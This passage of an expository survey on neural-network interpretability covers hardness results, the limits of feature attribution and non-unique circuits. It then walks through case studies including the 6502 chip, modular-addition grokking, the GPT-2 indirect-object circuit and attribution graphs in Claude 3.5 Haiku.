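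These results concern the worst case. A problem counts as hard if no fast method solves every instance, even if most instances that come up in practice are easy. The guard networks were built only for the proof, and training may never produce anything like them. The difficulty also depends on how much someone wants to know. A model with 100 yes/no inputs has 2^100 possible input combinations, and running it on all of them at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. But checking whether changing at most three of the 100 inputs would reverse a decision takes only 166,750 runs.

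Barceló and colleagues list their focus on the worst case as a limitation, and they do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability. A computer might need years to find the three test results that settled a patient's diagnosis, but her doctor could then read them in seconds.

### Searching inside the network

In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask similar questions about a model's internal units rather than its inputs. They call a set of units a sufficient circuit if it reproduces the network's output with all the other units removed. In the pencil network, h1 is a sufficient circuit for the input (1, 0), because without h2 the output is still 1. It is also sufficient for (0, 0) and (0, 1), but on (1, 1) it gives 2 instead of 0. A researcher who tested only the first three inputs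 would wrongly conclude that h2 does nothing.

Deciding whether a network has a sufficient circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete for a single input and Σ₂ᵖ-complete when the circuit must work for all inputs. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem stays hard in networks with few layers. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out fast methods guaranteed to find a circuit close to the smallest size. They get similar results for finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output, or whose activations, when copied from one run into another, make the second run produce the first run's output.

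A computer can do other searches quickly. To find units that are strongly active on one list of inputs and weakly active on another, it only has to run the network on both lists. It can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, a sufficient circuit that is known to need at least one of its units. One way is to remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last unit back. The resulting circuit is sufficient and needs that last unit, though it may include other units that are unnecessary.

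Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain the mixed results of an automated method that Conmy and colleagues introduced in 2023. The method removes components one at a time, as long as each removal has little effect on the network's behaviour. Because it runs fast, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why some of its circuits contain superfluous units or fail on inputs other than those used to find them. The explanation is reasonable, but a worst-case theorem cannot establish why a method failed on one particular network.

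Trained networks might have some structure that makes these searches easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. They are more hopeful about translating the single-input versions into SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true. SAT is NP-complete too, but programs often solve it reasonably well in practice. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also pursues automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees. If the standard assumptions hold, the hardness results rule out a fast method that works on every network, but a researcher trying to understand one network needs only a method that works on that one.

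### What feature attributions leave undetermined

Developers often skip these searches and use a quicker method such as SHAP, which assigns each input a share of the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the shares from such methods can be useless for some of the questions people use them to answer.

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output over a comparison group, called the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's sensitivity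 to each input along a path from the baseline to the case.

Suppose, for example, that a lender's model has one input, income, and that half the applicants in the comparison group have an income of 0 and the other half have an income of 10. The two possible models below have scores that change in a straight line between the incomes shown.

| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
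| Model A's score | 1 | 2.6 | 3 | 3.4 | 1 |
| Model B's score | 1 | 3.4 | 3 | 2.6 | 1 |

An applicant with an income of 5 scores 3 under either model, and the comparison group averages 1. Since there is only one input, any complete method must give income a share of +2 in both cases. But earning slightly more would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, and she cannot tell from the +2 alone which would happen.

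Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any two behaviours near a case and any attribution, one can construct two models that have those behaviours and share that attribution. They fix each model's behaviour near the case, then change its behaviour further away until the comparison average produces the required attribution. Linearity extends the construction to models with many inputs, because a model can ignore all but one of them. Anyone who relies on the attribution alone therefore has no guarantee of distinguishing the two behaviours better than chance.

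The theorem applies only if the class of models is rich enough to include the bent models, as the class of ReLU networks is, and the comparison group has members outside the neighbourhood of the case. It does not apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work correctly. It also does not cover plain gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes at the exact point of interest and do show whether the model is sensitive to sufficiently small changes in an input.

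A worst-case theorem doesn't establish how often attributions mislead people in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets. They trained ten networks per dataset and picked 20 test cases. To measure a feature's actual effect, they moved it up and down by as much as 10% of its range and reran the network. They checked whether the attributions predicted which direction raised the output, and whether the feature mattered much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image tests concerned individual pixels, so they are less informative about clinical heat maps, where a reader looks at whole regions.

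People do draw the conclusions that the theorem shows to be unreliable. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials by Liu and colleagues, who took SHAP-style values close to zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. A share of zero does not generally imply this, because the model can still respond strongly to the feature.

These results don't make the network itself impossible to understand. A lender with access to the model can change the applicant's income and rerun the model in almost no time. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend stating exactly what one wants to know, then querying the model repeatedly. The attribution was a correct answer to a different question, which was how to divide the gap between one score and the average.

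### Whether a network has one right explanation

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often assume that a network has a single algorithm to recover. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether the field's criteria lead to a single answer. They trained a network to compute XOR using two middle layers of three units each, which was small enough for a computer to try every candidate circuit.

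Some researchers look for a circuit first and then work out what its units do. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits, each of which computed XOR perfectly on its own. They also found that a single circuit could have several consistent interpretations.

Other researchers start with a hypothetical algorithm and look for activations that correspond to its steps. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace some of its activations with those from a run on another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Méloux and colleagues tried two algorithms that take inputs x1 and x2. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. The other checks whether x1 is on without x2, or x2 without x1. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 perfect ways to match them to parts of the network.

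Finding 85 circuits may be less of a problem than it seems. The test for a circuit measures accuracy and does not penalise unnecessary units, so some of the circuits may differ only in units they don't need. A network can also contain several mechanisms that produce the same answer, in which case it is correct to find several circuits. Two different algorithms passing the same test is harder to dismiss, because researchers swap activations precisely to tell algorithms apart. Researchers have also proposed competing interpretations of networks trained on arithmetic.

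Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could accept explanations that aren't unique, as long as they help predict or control the network. Alternatively, researchers could adopt stricter criteria or require an explanation to pass several kinds of test. The first option is attractive for someone who wants to answer new questions about a network. She can use either of two explanations if they agree on every question she cares about, and if they disagree about some input or change to the weights, she can run the network to find out which is wrong.

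That option fails if the test accepts everything. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if researchers may use any mapping between activations and the algorithm's steps. The main idea is that if every input produces a different pattern of activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the pattern and output whatever the chosen algorithm would have computed at that point. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores this way even with language models that had random parameters and could not do the task.

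The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings. Many researchers accept only linear ones, which treat each step of the algorithm as a direction in the space of activations, because a linear mapping can do little computing of its own. A match then provides more information about the network, but the method depends on an assumption about how networks store information. If a network encodes something in a curved or scattered pattern, a linear mapping will miss it. Sutter and colleagues conclude that matching activations to algorithms is uninformative without some such assumption. As a check, researchers can run the same search on an untrained network. If a mapping succeeds equally well there, it reveals nothing about what training produced. Méloux and colleagues found many matches in a network with only six middle units, so restricting the mapping does not guarantee a unique answer either.

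### Understanding as a shorter proof

One could also count the mapping as part of the explanation, so that complicating the mapping makes the explanation longer. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) do something close to this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, where they judge an account of a network by how much it shortens a proof that the network is accurate.

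A version of the pencil network with 40 inputs instead of two illustrates this. Its units are h1, the sum of all the inputs, and h2 = max(0, sum − 1), and a ReLU is applied to the output, so y = max(0, h1 − 2·h2). Someone who knows nothing about the network can prove that it detects "exactly one input is on" only by running it on all 2^40 combinations of inputs, about 1.1 trillion. Someone who notices that both units depend only on how many inputs are on has 41 cases to check, and a little algebra reduces these to three: none on gives 0, one on gives 1, and two or more give 0. This short proof would fail if she were wrong about what the units do.

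Gross and colleagues set out to prove a minimum accuracy for small transformers, the type of network used in language models. They had trained these transformers to pick the largest number from a short list. They devised 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the models worked, and a more faithful account of a model gave a guarantee closer to its true accuracy.

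The main obstacle was noise. A trained network deviates from its algorithm in many small ways, with no pattern that a short proof can exploit. A proof that allows for the worst combination of these deviations guarantees much less accuracy than the network has, while a proof that checks each deviation becomes long again. The method also measures only the understanding needed to prove accuracy on a task with an agreed right answer. A computer can check such a proof without anyone understanding it, and a guarantee about overall accuracy does not explain why the network made a particular mistake.

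## Reverse-engineering small systems whose every part is known

Several research groups have tried to work out how small systems with no hidden parts operate. If they fail, missing data can't be the reason, so either their methods are wrong for the job or the system is too hard for them to understand.

### A chip that engineers already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording tried the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip. (Kording and Lillicrap later argued that large networks probably have no compact description.) The chip was the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical version ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 had photographed the bare silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) were connected. Their reconstruction was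 accurate enough for a simulator to run the original games while recording the voltage on every wire.

Jonas and Kording knew what a good explanation of this chip looks like, because electrical engineering students learn it. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a decoder switches on the parts the instruction needs. To add two numbers, it switches on the arithmetic unit, which takes the numbers from small stores called registers and sends the result back to one. The arithmetic unit contains an adder made of one-bit adders, which are made of logic gates, each with a few transistors.

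Jonas and Kording recorded the chip starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated the games as a neuroscientist might treat three behaviours of an animal. Neuroscientists often try to learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what goes wrong when it is damaged. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent by jamming one transistor at a time in the "on" position and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and jamming any one of 186 others stopped exactly one game. Jamming most of the rest made no difference.

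A researcher who did not know the chip's design might claim to have discovered *Donkey Kong* transistors. Jonas and Kording called this finding "grossly misleading", because no transistor is specific to one game. The transistors belong to parts like adders, which any program can use, and one game happened to depend on a particular part while starting up.

They also tried six other kinds of analysis.

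| Method | Result | Comparison with the known design |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their wiring | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has one physical type; the groups reflect the surrounding circuits |
| Comparing each transistor's switching with screen brightness | A few transistors tracked the brightness of the latest pixel | The ones they examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
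| Looking for transistors that switch together | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall | Very simple interactions produce this pattern, which also occurs in brains |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that looked like brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether past activity in one region helps predict another | Some correct links, such as from the decoder to the status bits | It also linked two independent parts of the decoder and missed a real link in *Pitfall* |
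| Reducing all the activity to six underlying signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | Both are real, but neither explains how the chip carries out an instruction |

Some of these findings are true, but someone who had all of them would still not know that the chip fetches and decodes instructions, and so could not predict what it would do with a new program.

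### Were the methods to blame?

People do understand this chip, so the study can't be evidence that it is beyond human understanding. Jonas and Kording similarly say that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, just not with the approaches they were using. Starting up a game involves many functions at once, and the effects of jamming a transistor would have been much easier to interpret if the chip had only been adding. Jonas and Kording also think a better theory would have helped, because researchers who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

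One might also object that these methods were designed for brains. In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) suggests neural networks as a fairer test, since their units sum weighted inputs roughly as neurons do. She notes that researchers with full access to a network cannot fill gaps in an explanation by appealing to some region they failed to record.

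Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, ran such a test. They used an evolutionary procedure to produce a very small network that plays *Space Invaders*. It scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. They first removed one unit or one connection at a time, as Jonas and Kording had done. Removing a unit called neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, made almost no difference, but removing only its connection back to itself did more damage than any other single removal. The first result alone suggests that neuron 0 is irrelevant, while the second alone suggests that one of its connections is indispensable.

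Fakhar and Hilgetag then removed parts in many different combinations and averaged each part's contribution, using the same game-theory formula as SHAP. This time neuron 0 was the most important unit, because of that same self-connection. Removing parts in combination corrected an error caused by removing them one at a time, which supports the complaint about Jonas and Kording's methods. But it only ranked the parts by importance. To find out what neuron 0 did, they still had to study the mechanism, and they found that two units inhibit themselves and each other.

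Lindsay wants researchers to turn what their analysis suggests into a hypothesis, then test it with a new experiment on the same network. She also thinks it can help if nobody knows the answer in advance, because people who know the answer may credit their method with finding it. The microprocessor study did not have that problem, since its methods failed even though the answer was known. But a success would be convincing only if researchers explained a system that nobody designed.

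### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) explained a small transformer they had trained to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock work the same way with 12. The network's layer sizes imply about 227,000 parameters. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually answered almost all the others correctly.

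Nobody gave the network a method. Nanda and colleagues concluded that it had learned to treat numbers as angles:

1. The network turns each input a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, sets how far around the circle each step from one number to the next goes. The network mainly uses five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
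2. Its middle layers multiply and combine these coordinates, which adds the two angles:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, it computes a score:
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
   This equals 1, the highest possible value, when c is the right answer. Passing 113 only adds complete turns, which don't change the cosine.
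4. It adds up the scores from the five frequencies, giving some more weight than others, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The same procedure is easy to follow modulo 7, where 3 + 5 = 8 leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1 degrees. The angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. In coordinates, 3 is (−0.90, 0.43) and 5 is (−0.22, −0.97), and the formulas in step 2 combine them into (0.62, 0.78), the coordinates of 1. The score for each candidate c is cos(2π(8−c)/7). The table also includes the scores at frequencies 2 and 3.

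| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 3 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | −0.50 | 3 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but 0 and 2 score almost as high. Modulo 113, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998 at frequency 1, compared with 1 for the right answer, so a little noise could put one of them ahead. Different wrong answers score highly at each frequency, so adding several frequencies together gives the right answer a much higher total than any other.

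### How Nanda and colleagues tested the account

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the parameters. The table that converts input numbers into activations had noticeable strength at only six frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them. The weights connecting the network's 512 middle units to its output scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The rest made up less than 0.55% of the total size of those weights.

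They then fitted the formula in step 3 to the network's scores. With five adjustable numbers, one per frequency, the formula accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores across all pairs and candidate answers.

A good fit could still be a coincidence, so the researchers also changed the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network clearly worse, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the network's error by 70%. Most of what the account left out seems to have been noise that increased its error.

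Nanda and colleagues also found that, for 433 of the 512 units, a simple formula using one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the unit's behaviour. When they replaced all 433 units with these formulas, the error rose by 3% and the network's accuracy did not change. The other 79 units fit less well, so the abstract's phrase "fully reverse engineer" is a slight exaggeration.

The account also explained "grokking", a delayed jump in accuracy during training. Networks like this one first memorise their training examples and do badly on new pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, their accuracy on new pairs jumps to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could check how much earlier versions relied on them. They found that the circular method had developed gradually between about pass 1,400 and pass 9,400, while accuracy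 on new pairs was still poor. The jump came afterwards, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers. However, the researchers could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

This is good evidence that training can produce a network people can understand. The network's roughly 227,000 parameters carry out a four-step method, and people who know the steps can predict what will happen when they remove a frequency. The result doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording, because modular addition has a short rule, which makes it more like tic-tac-toe than Go.

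### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that a small change to the network can lead it to learn a different method for the same task. They trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was a standard transformer like Nanda and colleagues'. In the other, they fixed the attention mechanism, which moves information between positions in a text, so that it treated both inputs equally. Both networks learned to place numbers on circles, but only the standard one added angles as described above, a method they call the Clock algorithm.

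Adding angles requires multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's, which a standard attention mechanism can do but a fixed one can't. The second network took the midpoint between the two points instead. Pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre of the circle, so the network can determine the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the regions closest to each line look like slices.

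The midpoint method can't distinguish sums whose inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the exact centre, although their sums are 8 and 10. The score for an answer is therefore the Clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which shrinks as the two inputs get further apart on the circle. In the modulo 7 example, the four sums below show the difference between the two methods. All four leave a remainder of 1.

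| Sum | 4 + 4 | 0 + 1 | 3 + 5 | 2 + 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock score for the right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pizza score for the right answer | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.22 |

A network can compensate by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. The Pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues left it with only one circle, and 91.4% with three.

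Zhong and colleagues used the two formulas to tell the methods apart. They isolated each of the second network's three main circles in turn and compared the resulting scores with both formulas. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation, and the Clock formula for about 75%. A researcher who had thought only of the Clock might have taken 75% as decent support and attributed the rest to noise, because it is hard to know how good a fit has to be without trying a rival explanation.

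Zhong and colleagues also varied the network's width and how freely its attention mechanism could operate. As these settings changed, networks switched quite sharply between the two methods. Many ran several imperfect Pizzas at once, and some used methods that didn't involve circles. All of them had the same task and data, so people who know what a network was trained on still have to look inside it to find out which method it uses.

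McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the two methods have more in common than this suggests (*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, 2025). They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose someone is adding modulo 91, which is 7 × 13. If the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it must be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number below 91 on both lists.

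A prime number such as 59 has no factors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each unit responds to a group of numbers that are close together on its circle. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and only the right answer fits all the groups well. When they rescaled units from a Clock, a Pizza and a plainer network to a common frequency, the units' responses looked alike. They also predicted that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, so doubling the modulus adds roughly a fixed number of frequencies. They found this pattern in networks trained on many moduli.

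That prediction is stronger evidence than the resemblance between units, because it could easily have been wrong. But Clock and Pizza still carry out the common plan in different ways. A person who knew only the plan could not predict that one of the networks would have trouble with numbers on opposite sides of a circle.

### An explanation that other researchers revised

Zhong and colleagues found a different method in a different network. Researchers also disagreed about networks trained under the same conditions to do group multiplication. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be combined, such as the 120 ways of shuffling five cards. Doing one shuffle after another always gives one of the same 120. Researchers train a network to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle equivalent to doing one and then the other.

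In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended the circular method to such groups. Mathematicians can assign each shuffle a matrix, or grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks do this multiplication and then pick the shuffle whose matrix best matches the product. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method becomes the one Nanda and colleagues found. The account was attractive because a single method covered every group.

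Later in 2023, *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, by Stander, Yu and colleagues, reported a different method in networks trained on shuffles. The networks sort shuffles into sets called cosets. One set contains every shuffle that moves the card in place 1 to place 3. If the first shuffle moves the card in place 1 to place 4, and the second moves the card in place 4 to place 3, the combined shuffle must move the card in place 1 to place 3, which only 24 of the 120 shuffles do. A few more facts of this kind leave only one candidate, and the network never has to multiply matrices. McCracken and colleagues say this finding refutes the claim that networks solve every group by the matrix method, and they see the cosets as fitting their own account.

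The two explanations are easy to confuse. The simplest matrix for a shuffle of five cards is a grid of 0s and 1s that records where each card goes, so one entry shows whether the card in place 1 moves to place 3. Finding these entries in a network's activations is therefore compatible with both explanations. Telling them apart requires a different test, one that checks whether the network multiplies the matrices.

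In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues reported structure that both earlier papers had missed and gave a fuller account that partly reconciled their explanations. They checked this account by converting it into a short proof of a network's accuracy, using the approach of Gross and colleagues. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on shuffles of five objects, but not for the rest. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

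Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's warning that the pleasure of understanding something often feels just like the pleasure of misunderstanding it. The matrix explanation was elegant, and competent researchers had tested it on networks they could inspect completely. Full access didn't prevent the mistake, but it made it fairly quick to find, because other researchers could train the same kind of network and look again.

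### From arithmetic to a language model

Nanda and colleagues were cautious about larger models. Their network used a single circuit for one simple task, and analyzing it still took a great deal of work by hand. Large models have many more circuits and use them for much harder tasks, so the team thought researchers would have to automate much of the analysis.

Researchers could save effort if different networks learned the same circuits. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call this the universality hypothesis and write that attempts to understand large language models would be practically doomed if it were false. This seems too strong, because researchers could still study a single important model. But they would have to start again with each new model, and the results on addition suggest they might have to do so even after a small change in design.

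Wang, Variengien and colleagues made an early attempt to explain part of a real language model in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object.

The model has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one word to another. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 of them and sorted these into seven groups. Three groups detect that "John" has appeared twice. A fourth moves this information to the end of the sentence and uses it to steer a fifth, the "name movers", away from John. The name movers then copy the remaining name, Mary, to the output. The sixth group makes the right answer less likely, for unclear reasons. The seventh contains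 backups, which do little unless someone disables the name movers, when they take over much of the work. A researcher who disabled only the name movers would have seen very little change and might have concluded that they didn't matter, much as single removals had misled Fakhar and Hilgetag about neuron 0.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Wang and colleagues kept its 26 heads working and replaced every other head's output with its average over similar sentences with other names. With this change, the model kept 87% of its original preference for "Mary" over "John". Their stricter tests pointed to remaining gaps in the explanation.

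The 87% figure depends on choices that the researchers could reasonably have made differently. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders examined several of these choices. Researchers can replace a head's output with an average or with its output on a different sentence. They can cut out whole heads or only the connections between them, at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues found that these seemingly minor changes could alter a circuit's score a great deal. They concluded that the scores reflect the researchers' choices as well as the circuit itself.

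Replacing the other heads' outputs with their averages over sentences with other names preserves whatever those sentences have in common, including the information that the next word should be a name. The circuit then only has to choose between names. If the researcher sets those outputs to zero instead, the circuit has to do the whole task, including recognising that a name belongs there. The two tests therefore give different scores even when both are done well, so a score means little unless the researcher also states what the rest of the model was still contributing.

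In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they do it may widen as models grow. One reason is that explanations of larger models can be harder to check. Nanda and colleagues could check their account against all 12,769 possible inputs. Nobody can list every sentence a language model might receive, so Wang and colleagues could test their account of the circuit in GPT-2 small only on the kinds of sentences they had thought to try.

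## Studies of the internals of large language models

Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small used whole attention heads as its parts, but a head may do different jobs in different sentences. Explaining more of a model's behaviour requires smaller parts with more consistent meanings. Neurons, the network's individual units, are smaller, but many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, calls such neurons polysemantic. One likely cause is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them.

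### Three topics in two numbers

Suppose a network has only two numbers to record whether a text mentions Texas, rabbits or fever. Since it has too few numbers to use one per topic, it can give each topic a direction in the plane, 120 degrees from the other two. Texas is (1, 0), rabbits are (−0.5, 0.87) and fever is (−0.5, −0.87). When a text mentions several topics, the network adds their coordinates.

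A later part of the network can check for a topic by multiplying each of the two numbers by the topic's corresponding coordinate, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero, as a ReLU unit does.

| Text mentions | First number | Second number | Reading for Texas | Reading for rabbits | Reading for fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Rabbits | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
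| Fever | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Texas and rabbits | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when a text mentions only one topic. With two topics they drop to half, and with all three they cancel out, as if the text mentioned none of them. Such errors are tolerable because most topics are absent from most texts. A real model also has thousands of numbers instead of two, so it can fit a great many directions that barely interfere with each other.

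Someone who studied only the first number would find that it rises for Texas and falls for rabbits and fever, but this pattern is not a useful concept. The topics correspond to directions, so a person who can read every activation still has to work out which directions to examine.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds the directions

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder turns a set of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f = max(0, Wx + b), where W and b are its own weights and biases. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the list. Each feature has a direction, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's strength and adds them all up to get x̂. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

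‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f1 + f2 + … + fn)

The first term is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the strengths to zero. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much the penalty counts.

The penalty favours features that match the topics. An autoencoder with a rabbit feature can rebuild (−0.5, 0.87) using that feature alone, at strength 1. An autoencoder whose features point along the axes can rebuild it equally well, but it needs two features, with strengths 0.5 and 0.87, so its penalty is 1.37λ instead of λ.

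The example also shows where reconstruction errors come from. If the encoder uses the readings in the table, a text about both Texas and rabbits gets a strength of 0.5 for each. The decoder then produces (0.25, 0.43), which has the right direction but only half the right length. Raising λ makes the lists shorter and easier to read, but usually makes the errors larger.

People name an autoencoder's features, usually by reading the texts that activate each feature most strongly. Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are typically much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active. Features can also be narrower than the concept a person has in mind. The team wrote twelve prompts that one of Anthropic's models completed with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Features in larger sets tended to be even more specific, so what counts as one feature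 depends partly on how many the researcher chose to have the autoencoder learn. Barez and colleagues list as another known problem that features can differ between training runs that start from different random numbers.

### From features to an attribution graph

A list of active features describes the network's state at one point, but it doesn't explain how that state leads to an answer. Ameisen and colleagues trace the connections in five steps:

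1. They train a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding a set of activations, it predicts what the model's feed-forward layers (the ones made of neurons) will output from what goes into them. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones.
2. They put the transcoder in place of those layers. The result is a replacement model, built from features instead of neurons.
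3. For the one prompt they want to explain, they copy the attention patterns from the original model's run and add corrections for everything the transcoder got wrong. On that prompt, the replacement's output now matches the original's exactly.
4. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it affects. The arrow's strength is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight connecting the two. With the attention patterns fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
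5. They delete the features and arrows that matter least. With their usual settings, this removes about nine tenths of the features and a fifth of the behaviour explained.

Even after pruning, the resulting attribution graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows, so researchers group related features by hand until the graph is small enough to follow. The graph describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. To test whether it does, researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

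### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

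The graph suggested that it did both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated a group that the team labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" groups together activated "say Austin". Other arrows went directly from Dallas to Austin, skipping Texas.

Suppressing the Dallas features in the original model weakened the Texas features but left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

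In the most convincing test, Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". A person could have predicted this from knowing that the model identifies the state before the capital, but not from having memorised that it says "Austin". This counts as understanding by the modest standard of being able to answer new questions about a model without simply running it, but it covers only one sentence.

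The tests are less strict than they sound. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed whole groups of features at once, often pushing them well below zero. Their method guaranteed that some effects on nearby features would match the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output, which were not guaranteed to match.

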